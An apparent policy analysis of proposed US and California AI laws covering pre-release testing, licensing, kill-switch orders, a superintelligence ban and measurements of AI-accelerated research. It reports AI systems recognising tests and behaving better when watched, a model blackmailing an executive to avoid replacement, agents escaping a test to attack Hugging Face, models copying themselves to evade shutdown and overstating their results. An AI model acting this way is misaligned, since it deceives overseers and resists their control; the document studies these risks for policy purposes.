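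Aircraft engineers estimate the probability of much rarer failures from the failure rates of individual parts. US guidance treats a failure that would destroy an airliner as acceptable only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test an aircraft for that long. But if each of two independent parts fails about once in 30,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours, so adding a backup can bring the aircraft close to the target.

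An AI regulator cannot rely on trials, because the relevant disaster is too rare and too dangerous to observe in one. It also cannot calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate parts, because a language model has no set of parts with known rates. Engineers can use a second copy of the model to check the first, but the copies share the same weights and will often make the same mistake, so multiplying their failure rates would badly understate the chance that both fail. A pill keeps its chemical formula, but a developer may update a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools, so a regulator would have to decide which changes require a new approval.

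Government approval also misses some safety problems in medicine and aviation. Of 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent warning or a formal safety notice (Downing et al., 2017). The FAA, the US aviation regulator, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that the FAA had not properly understood forced their noses down.

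Supporters of licensing also have a good reply in the history of drug regulation. Congress required approval of new drugs in 1938, long before controlled trials became routine, and did not require proof that the drugs worked until 1962. Manufacturers then had to pay for better trials to sell new drugs. S. 2938 could have a similar effect by creating a steady demand for AI tests before anyone has to pass them. This is a reason to start testing now, but it does not justify trusting the first results.

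### Do tests predict what a released model will do?

A regulator can trust a test that finds a dangerous ability much more than one that finds none. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a banking program, it can find such flaws. If it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, given it too few tools or stopped too soon, and someone else may get the result a month after release. The model might even have failed on purpose.

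Predicting how a model will choose to behave is harder, because it may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

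A model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional job in which it discovered that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive 55.1% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, but 6.5% of the time when it wrote that this was a test. The researchers had not assigned those beliefs at random, so something else about the conversations might explain part of the difference. That September, Apollo Research and OpenAI provided stronger evidence by editing models' written reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested. They found that awareness of a test reduced covert misbehaviour.

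Developers have since replaced the models in those experiments, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the problem has grown. It would be especially serious for a regulator that runs a standard set of tests, which developers can study in advance.

Better tests can help. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described tests in which a new model writes the next reply in real conversations, with the users' identities removed. Models were less likely to identify these as tests. The method also exposed a new kind of misbehaviour before release, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while letting users think it had searched for information. The method is good for finding common faults but much less useful for anticipating a catastrophe, since past conversations contain few or no examples of one.

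The conditions of a test matter as much as its realism. OpenAI's experiments after the July attack suggested that the controls around its public products make such behaviour far rarer. Evaluators who tested the model without those controls could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from those who tested the product, and both could be right. A law that required "safe" test results would have to specify whether the test applied to the model alone or to the product.

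Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million conversations, they would need about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still fail 100 times a day. Automated systems can run that many tests for simple requests, but hardly for tasks that take an agent days.

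Testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", the law professor Daniel Ho has cautioned, Biometric Update reported. He urged lawmakers to combine it with a system for reporting harm afterwards. S. 2938 has no permanent system for reporting incidents. Cantwell's continuous testing would partly answer Ho's objection.

### What a government pass would be worth

The value of approval depends on how many dangerous models the tests catch. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous and that the tests wrongly reject 5% of safe models. The table compares tests that catch 80% of the dangerous models with tests that catch only 20%, perhaps because the models can detect when they are being tested. All these figures are invented for illustration.

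| | Tests catch 80% | Tests catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Safe models blocked | About 50 of 990 | About 50 of 990 |
| Chance that a blocked model is dangerous | 14% | 4% |
| Chance that an approved model is dangerous | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Before testing, a particular model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. Good tests reduce that chance almost fivefold for models that pass. Weak tests barely change it, and they could do harm if customers or the developer's staff relaxed their precautions because the government had approved the model.

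Even with good tests, most blocked models would be safe. A regulator should therefore study a model more closely when it fails a test, and refuse it permanently only if later evidence supports that. It could also approve a limited release. The government did something like this in mid-2026 when it asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first. A staged release produces evidence from real use while fewer people have access, but a developer cannot stage the release of an open-weight model once it has published the weights.

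### The cost of delay

If a new model would add 1% to a company's $50 billion in yearly revenue, each week of delay would cost the company about $9.6 million in sales. A 45-day review would cost it around $62 million, and a ten-month review like the FDA's about $417 million. Its customers would also lose by waiting for a better product. If their losses were ten times the company's lost sales, the 45-day delay would cost them and the company about $680 million together.

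At the earlier value of $13 trillion for a pandemic that kills a million Americans, a $680 million review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a pandemic by more than about 1 in 19,000. A review that only delayed the model and found nothing would barely lower that chance, so the case for delay depends partly on how thorough the tests are. Thorough tests could justify a wait of several weeks for a model with new abilities in biology, but a fixed wait for every minor update would be hard to defend.

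Delaying a release can also reduce safety. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and banks or hospitals may need it to repair their systems before criminals get a similar one. Early access for defenders would reduce this risk, but it would also make the approving agency responsible for choosing which organisations get protection first.

### Would the government have enough experts?

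CAISI's appropriation is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, including equipment, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for the computing power that large tests need. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year and allowed CAISI to pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that mandatory evaluation under OpenAI's plan would not control much without enough evaluators. Under the MONITOR Act, a shortage of evaluators could instead keep harmless models off the market.

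Private verifiers could provide some of the staff. ARI objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that an independent private market for this work does not yet exist, so the government should do it first and gradually hand it over to private verifiers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports licensed private verifiers, also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, but it would have CAISI develop shared testing methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. That would let CAISI concentrate on science, and companies might discuss their failures more openly with an agency that could not punish them.

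ARI has the better argument for the next few years. A licensing law that depended on verifiers who did not yet exist would either stop releases or push the regulator into accepting weak ones. Developers could pay for the government's work, as drug companies do. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug. If developers paid $5 million for each of 20 new models a year, the fees would match the $100 million in the June draft. The regulator would then depend on the industry for its budget, but no developer could choose its own evaluator.

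Government testers also have information that companies lack. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites the government's classified intelligence, secure computing environments and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. A company's biologists may be unable to tell whether a model's answer solves the problem that has stopped a real weapons programme, because the government keeps that problem secret. This is a strong reason to involve the government in weapons tests, but a weaker one for tests of whether a model deceives its users, because developers have most of the expertise there.

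### Political misuse

An official who can refuse a licence can punish a company for something unrelated to safety. An administration might delay a model because its maker had criticised the president or supported the other party. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. The order covered only government purchases, but it showed that a president may care about a model's political slant as well as its dangers.

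The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act would both let the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, block models. S. 2938 gives officials less opportunity to refuse a model, but they could keep demanding documents until a release was no longer worth much. The bill's broad list of harms, including effects on competition and the labour market, would give them many subjects to ask about.

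Written criteria would limit this power. An official who refused to approve a model because it could help someone make biological weapons would have to produce test results, which a judge could compare with the criteria and with earlier decisions. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, and classified tests would be hard for anyone outside the government to challenge. Congress could give the decision to a board whose members come from both parties and serve fixed terms, require the board to publish its reasons, and set a short deadline for court review.

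Current practice, as ARI describes it, has fewer of these protections. A company that gives in to an informal request gets no written decision to appeal, and it may hesitate to sue officials who will also review its next model. A narrow licensing law could therefore reduce political misuse, but a vague one would give every future president the same discretion that officials have now.

### Why companies should not judge their own products

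A developer that releases a model early keeps the extra sales, but other people would suffer most of the losses from a catastrophe. Competition makes this worse, because even a cautious company may believe that waiting would only let a less careful rival go first. A common rule removes this reason to rush, at least among developers the law can reach, because they must all meet the same standard before release.

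Jacobs summed up the principle behind the SAFE AI Act as "No industry gets to police itself". Maloy, its Republican sponsor, argued more modestly that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework". The events of July support both of them, because OpenAI's staff had an early warning and still let the evaluation continue. Outside evaluators might not have recognised the warning either, but they would have had less reason to avoid a delay.

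Those events also show the main limit of a release licence, which is that it does not cover models a developer keeps in-house. OpenAI never intended to release its research model, so the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not have applied to it. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could have demanded the model's weights, but the bill's ban on deployment covers only models that leave the developer's custody. In their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would provide this. Even that examination might have come too late, because the agents escaped during a test. Evaluators would have to approve the test environment before they tested the model.

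## When could a government order a model to be shut down?

The federal government has already taken two AI models off the market, using a law written for another purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked access for all users. The block was temporary, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that officials had not publicly explained the controls. LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that Congress urgently needed to write a proper framework.

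Three texts written since then would explicitly let officials stop a model. They differ on how serious a problem must be first, and on whether an official or a judge decides.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) just after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The attack helped to publicise the bill but cannot have inspired it, because the text is dated July 13, when OpenAI's agents were still inside Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI did not know it.

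The bill applies to AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It covers companies that operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Department of Homeland Security would work through its cybersecurity agency and could revise these definitions every year.

Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to require these companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the whole system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The bill does not expressly require companies to practise these measures.

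The homeland security secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their consent. The president can dismiss all three, so the consultation would add expertise but very little independence. The company would have to carry out the order, warn its users, and preserve the model's weights and activity records for investigators. The department would check the company's compliance, on site if necessary, and report to Congress.

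The bill lists four kinds of incident. The first is a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, and the second is a model hiding an ability or action from a monitoring system. In the third, a model does something its developer or operator did not intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that nobody intended. Only the third requires any harm. Read literally, the fourth could cover a coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. The main protection against an absurd order is that the required action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

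The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the July attack and the trouble over Anthropic's models. The bill's wording fits neither case well. Every covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when the July attack happened. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once the agents reached the public internet. That is probably the better reading, but OpenAI would have an argument against it. Lieu's office was worried about the hacking ability of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but merely having a dangerous ability is not a covered incident.

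The bill sets a maximum penalty of $2 million a day for breaking its general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger penalty would ruin a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that earned $50 billion a year from one model, or about $137 million a day, would lose far more revenue by shutting the model down than it would by paying the penalty. The department could also ask the attorney general to sue, and the largest companies would probably fear defying a federal judge more than they would fear the penalty.

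### Anthropic's draft

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In a framework that month, Anthropic asked for the government to have legal authority to "block or delay" them (Quartz, 2026). Under the draft bill that *Politico* published on October 16, the government would have to go to a judge to use that authority.

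Under the draft, the Commerce Department would petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that met the 50-person or $1 billion threshold and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026).

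Hashim explains that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators who had tested the model. In an ordinary challenge to a federal agency, judges usually give some weight to the officials' technical judgement. Here the department would have to prove its case from the beginning to a judge who may never have read a safety evaluation.

The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge who had just found an imminent risk of mass death would be very unlikely to ignore that harm. But the developer's lawyers would have a statutory list of reasons to refuse the order, with no equivalent list for the government's lawyers.

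The draft's ban on suspensions by any other federal agency would contradict the Kill Switch Act, so Congress could not sensibly pass both as written. An Anthropic spokesperson told TechSpot that the draft represented the proposals the company had been advocating since June. After the backlash, Anthropic promised to rewrite its wording on state laws but did not promise to change the court procedure.

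### The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency authority. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs described this authority as "targeted" and said it would apply when models "pose a serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for corporate risk managers, objects that this standard relies on judgement without specifying how much evidence is needed to meet it. The same objection applies to California's proposals of November 18, 2026, which would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an "emergency".

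The vagueness is a bigger problem because the secretary could issue these orders during the 18 months before most of the act took effect. Officials could therefore decide which models were too dangerous before the government's safety standards applied.

| | AI Kill Switch Act, text of July 13, 2026 | Anthropic's draft, published October 16, 2026 | SAFE AI Act, outline of November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
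| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | Imminent catastrophic risk, with no alternative | "Serious and immediate danger" |
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary | Federal district judge | Commerce secretary |
| Standard of proof | The secretary "determines" that the incident occurred | Government must convince the judge, without deference | Not in the sponsors' announcement |
| Duration | No limit | No limit reported | Not in the sponsors' announcement |
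| Appeal | To the secretary within 48 hours; to an appeals court within 60 days | Ordinary appeal from the judge's decision | Sponsors promise "due process" |

The Kill Switch Act's appeal process would be hard on a company that had done nothing wrong. The order would stay in force while the company asked the secretary to reconsider, and the request would fail automatically if the secretary did not reply within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but only within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, and the bill does not specify what a company must show to restart its model. A company that spent three months fixing a fault could therefore miss the deadline to challenge the order in court, and then only the secretary could lift it.

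### A dangerous model before anyone is hurt

Suppose an independent evaluator finds that a released model can guide a novice through the hardest steps of making a dangerous virus. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used it that way.

The department probably could not issue an order under the Kill Switch Act. The discovery took place in a structured test, which the definition excludes, and nobody has died. The department could subpoena the company's records to look for a real user who had received the same help. If it found one, it could argue that the model had disobeyed its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", one of the bill's examples of a loss of control. But those examples concern a model pursuing an unintended goal, which a model that answers a question is hardly doing.

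The government could issue an order only after an incident had happened. The bill would still help a developer that wanted to act, because the developer would have working controls. The department could also write rules requiring those controls to include milder measures for a "credible risk" of an incident. The bill uses "credible risk" only in its instructions about those measures, although Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised it for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

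Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The department would then need to prepare its own case, which might mean repeating the tests. In ordinary emergencies, federal judges can issue temporary orders within a day or two. If the draft allows that procedure, an order within about a week is conceivable, but a contested case could take months.

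The government might well lose. The developer's lawyers would argue that no catastrophe was imminent, because an attacker would still need to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and do the work. The government could reasonably cite *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), a case about contaminated land in which the US Supreme Court accepted that a danger can be imminent when the threat exists now, even if its effects come later. But the developer could offer to add a stronger filter for biology questions. A judge who thought the filter would work could not order a shutdown, because the draft requires that no alternative exist. That would be a good result if the filter did work, but testing it takes time, and customers could keep using the model while the case was argued.

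Of the three texts, the SAFE AI Act is the only one under which an early shutdown order looks likely. Government evaluators would already be working inside the company, and the commerce secretary could act within days, perhaps on the same day. The secretary would have to decide that the danger was "immediate", and the meaning of that word could be disputed just as "imminent" could. But the secretary would settle the question first, and the company would have to challenge the decision afterwards.

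### What a shutdown can physically stop

A hosted model consists of weights stored on servers and the programs that run them. When staff stop those programs, the model produces nothing more. This also stops agents, because an agent needs new output from the model for each step. But software that an agent has already installed on someone else's computer can keep running. Staff must also be able to stop the programs without the model's help, which can be hard at companies that increasingly rely on AI to run their own systems.

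A developer may not know where all its models are running. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI at first missed one version of its research model. Cloud companies also run copies of some developers' models in their own data centres. The Kill Switch Act could directly cover a cloud company that earned enough from the model. Otherwise, the developer would need a contract or a technical control that let it stop the cloud company's copies.

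A sudden shutdown could affect users who have done nothing wrong, such as a bank that uses the model to detect fraud or a hospital that uses it to schedule operations. The Kill Switch Act would require the department to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing its rules. If only the newest version of the model was dangerous, an earlier version would be a good replacement. In the biology case, blocking questions about viruses would leave the bank unaffected. Bureau of AI advises companies to document what would stop working if they lost an AI system, and to run a live drill where they can.

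Customers abroad also worry that an official in Washington could switch off a service they depend on. By July 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch", according to a Reuters report quoted in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would help American developers win customers. That seems right if the developer controls the switch, but giving control to the US government could easily drive foreign customers away.

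An order to the developer does not affect copies that other people hold. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Someone with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy them in about 13 minutes. If someone stole the weights, the police would have to find the thief. A model could also copy itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which supports the bill, notes that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to do this to avoid being shut down.

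Developers of open-weight models let people download copies. An order could make websites remove the download and stop cloud companies from offering the model. This would deter casual users, but anyone who already had a copy and suitable chips could keep running it. Rep. Ted Lieu told CNBC in August that Congress should act quickly because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking companies, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). His bill could reliably stop only closed-weight models. A company that published weights but offered no hosted service would probably fall outside its definitions. The homeland security secretary could extend those definitions, but no rule could recall copies already downloaded, so the government's best opportunity to stop an open-weight model is before its release.

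### How easily should officials be able to use the power?

Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is fairly easy to support, since a company without one could not stop its own product in an emergency. It is harder to agree on who should be able to order a shutdown.

The argument for a narrow power is that officials might use a broad one to punish a company they dislike. A shutdown order can destroy a business within weeks as customers move elsewhere, even if a court later finds the order unlawful. Anthropic has reason to fear such punishment. Faegre Drinker's *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments* recounts that the company refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a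 supply-chain risk, and the administration told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that Anthropic said business partners were reconsidering their contracts. A federal judge in California paused the measures.

In August 2026 the California court ruled that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The dispute is good evidence that officials may use a security power during a quarrel about something else. It also weakens the idea that a judge is sufficient protection, because the Washington majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, and a shutdown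 order would raise similar security questions.

Supporters of a broad power worry that officials will have to wait too long. Mowshowitz called the conditions in Anthropic's draft an "absurdly high bar". Whether an imminence test is too strict depends largely on the threat. A late shutdown still helps if agents are attacking a power grid, because the attack needs the model at every step. But someone planning an attack with a biological weapon may need the model only for advice. He would then already have the instructions by the time the attack was imminent, and a shutdown would not stop him from using them.

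Regulators who wait for clearer evidence can act too late, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. After the first crash in October 2018, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a repair the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, and the agency grounded the fleet three days later. It already had the legal power to ground the fleet after the first crash, which suggests that a broad power is of little use unless officials are willing to act on a probability.

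How high that probability must be should depend on what the order would cost. Suppose a full shutdown costs a company $137 million a day and its customers ten times as much, or about $1.5 billion a day in total. At the earlier value of $13 trillion for a pandemic that kills a million Americans, the order is worthwhile if it prevents a daily risk of more than about 1 in 8,600. If blocking biology questions prevented the same risk at a hundredth of the cost, a daily risk of about 1 in 860,000 would be enough. Officials should therefore need much less evidence to restrict one ability than to turn off a whole model. The Kill Switch Act's requirement of proportionate action is consistent with this, but the bill undermines that requirement by making officials wait for an incident before ordering even the mildest measure.

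Congress could also allow immediate shutdowns but limit how long they last. In ordinary federal cases, a judge can issue an urgent order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A shutdown law could let the secretary order an immediate shutdown based on written test results, with the same time limit. To keep the model off for longer, the government would have to convince a judge before the order expired.

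## Can a law limit how fast or how far AI is developed?

Shutdown orders apply to models that already exist, but Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prevent artificial superintelligence from being built. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* announced the "forthcoming legislation" on September 3, 2026. The announcement mentioned the attack on Hugging Face but did not include the bill's full text, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23.

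### What the ban would prohibit

The bill would ban developing or deploying any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, the first covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This second definition is closer to a legal definition of existential risk than anything in the frontier bills, and it would cover a permanent loss of human control even if nobody died.

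The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, had written safety rules and set up a model review process. The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown. If a developer had built a superintelligence anyway, it would supervise the system's destruction. Developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems even after the pause, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

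A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means dissolving the company.

The sponsors' summary gives no fixed end date for the pause. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in 2010, and a new department would need more time after opening to write rules, so two years is a reasonable guess. The length would depend heavily on the president, who would choose the department's head and could end the pause quickly with weak rules or extend it by letting the rulemaking drag on.

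Representative Ro Khanna has planned a narrower federal bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. It would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and would add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026).

### Would "match or exceed" cover today's models?

The Associated Press report in Fortune paraphrased the first definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. "Match" is a lower bar, and the summary does not specify which humans a model has to match.

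| Human comparison | Would the best models of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|
| An average adult, on written and computer-based tasks | Almost certainly |
| A typical specialist in each field | In many fields, including programming, mathematics and virology |
| The best specialist in each field | In some fields, but probably not across a broad range |
| A large organisation of specialists working for months | Probably not |

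On the first reading, the ban would already cover products that hundreds of millions of people use, and the new department would have to supervise their destruction. Sanders and Casar presumably don't intend this. Their bill has separate rules for pausing and then approving advanced AI, and those rules would serve little purpose if every advanced system were already an illegal superintelligence. Because judges usually try to give each part of a statute some effect, they would probably choose a stricter comparison.

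An engineer who could face 20 years in prison needs to know in advance whether the law covers their work. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because nobody could reliably tell which crimes it covered. A defendant could similarly argue that the phrase "a broad range of domains or tasks" is too vague.

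Congress could fix much of this by specifying how to compare AI systems with people. For example, it might ban systems that outperform the best human specialists on 90% of a published list of tasks. Developers could then test a model on those tasks during training and stop before they broke the law. However, the list would soon need revision, and developers could train a model to fail the tasks.

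The second definition describes the danger better, but officials could not safely test for it. They would have to infer a model's ability to disempower humanity from smaller abilities, such as hacking, copying itself and deceiving its monitors. Today's models probably do not meet the definition, since METR judged early in 2026 that the companies' agents could not yet keep a rogue deployment going against strong security measures. The word "undermining" makes this less certain, because a prosecutor could argue that a model able to break into government networks can undermine the government.

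### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Other proposals would limit how fast AI is developed instead of how far. Their supporters worry mainly about recursive self-improvement, and the best public evidence on it comes from a METR study of Anthropic.

Between mid-August and late October 2026, METR placed a small team inside Anthropic, whose combined working time came to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test results, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

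The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the tests gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' models. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

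METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

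Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, because publishing research secrets would undermine an effort to slow a race. But the redactions leave legislators relying on METR's judgement. A regulator with legal access could see the evidence without publishing it.

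The company's own public risk report in August was more cautious, putting the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version said the true figure could plausibly be above two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If a law limited the speed-up to a factor of two, a company could stay below the limit by choosing a lower estimate from several equally defensible ones.

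A small experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gives some independent support. METR randomly assigned people either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight working hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment was a pilot on a single task with an easily measured goal, and it compared two models with each other, so it did not measure the total benefit of using AI.

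AI still does poorly at some of the most creative parts of research. The research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally studied the questions rejected both results.

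These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work in a research project six times as fast and leaves the other 40% unchanged. The project then takes 0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 6 = 0.5 of the original time, so it goes twice as fast even though AI contributes nothing to the hardest part. If AI did its 60% instantly, the project would still take 0.4 of the original time, so it could never go more than 2.5 times as fast. Runaway self-improvement would therefore require AI to take over the remaining work too.

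The main disagreement is whether this will happen soon. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The Epoch results are a reason to doubt such an extrapolation. But models are changing quickly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models' research abilities are getting harder to measure.

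Even the lower estimates matter for a law's timetable. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. In that time, developers would make about 20 months' worth of progress at 1.1 times the earlier pace, or about 34 months' worth at 1.9 times.

### California's cap on research computing

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how much of a company's computing power goes into making AI more capable. State senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. Becker expects this to cover five laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

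From April 1, 2027, these companies could use only a certain percentage of their computing for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill as introduced leaves the percentage blank. If legislators chose 20%, a company with one million chips could use 200,000 for research. If it bought another million chips, it could use 400,000.

The table assumes that the company would otherwise use 60% of its chips for research and that it doubles its chips every year.

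| Date | Total chips | Research chips with no cap | Research chips under a 20% cap | Research chips under a fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 1 million | 600,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| April 2028 | 2 million | 1.2 million | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| April 2029 | 4 million | 2.4 million | 800,000 | 200,000 |

The percentage cap cuts research computing by two thirds at the start, but the permitted amount then grows as fast as the company. After about 19 months, the company would again have 600,000 research chips. A percentage cap therefore delays the growth of research computing, while a fixed cap would limit it for as long as the state enforced the cap.

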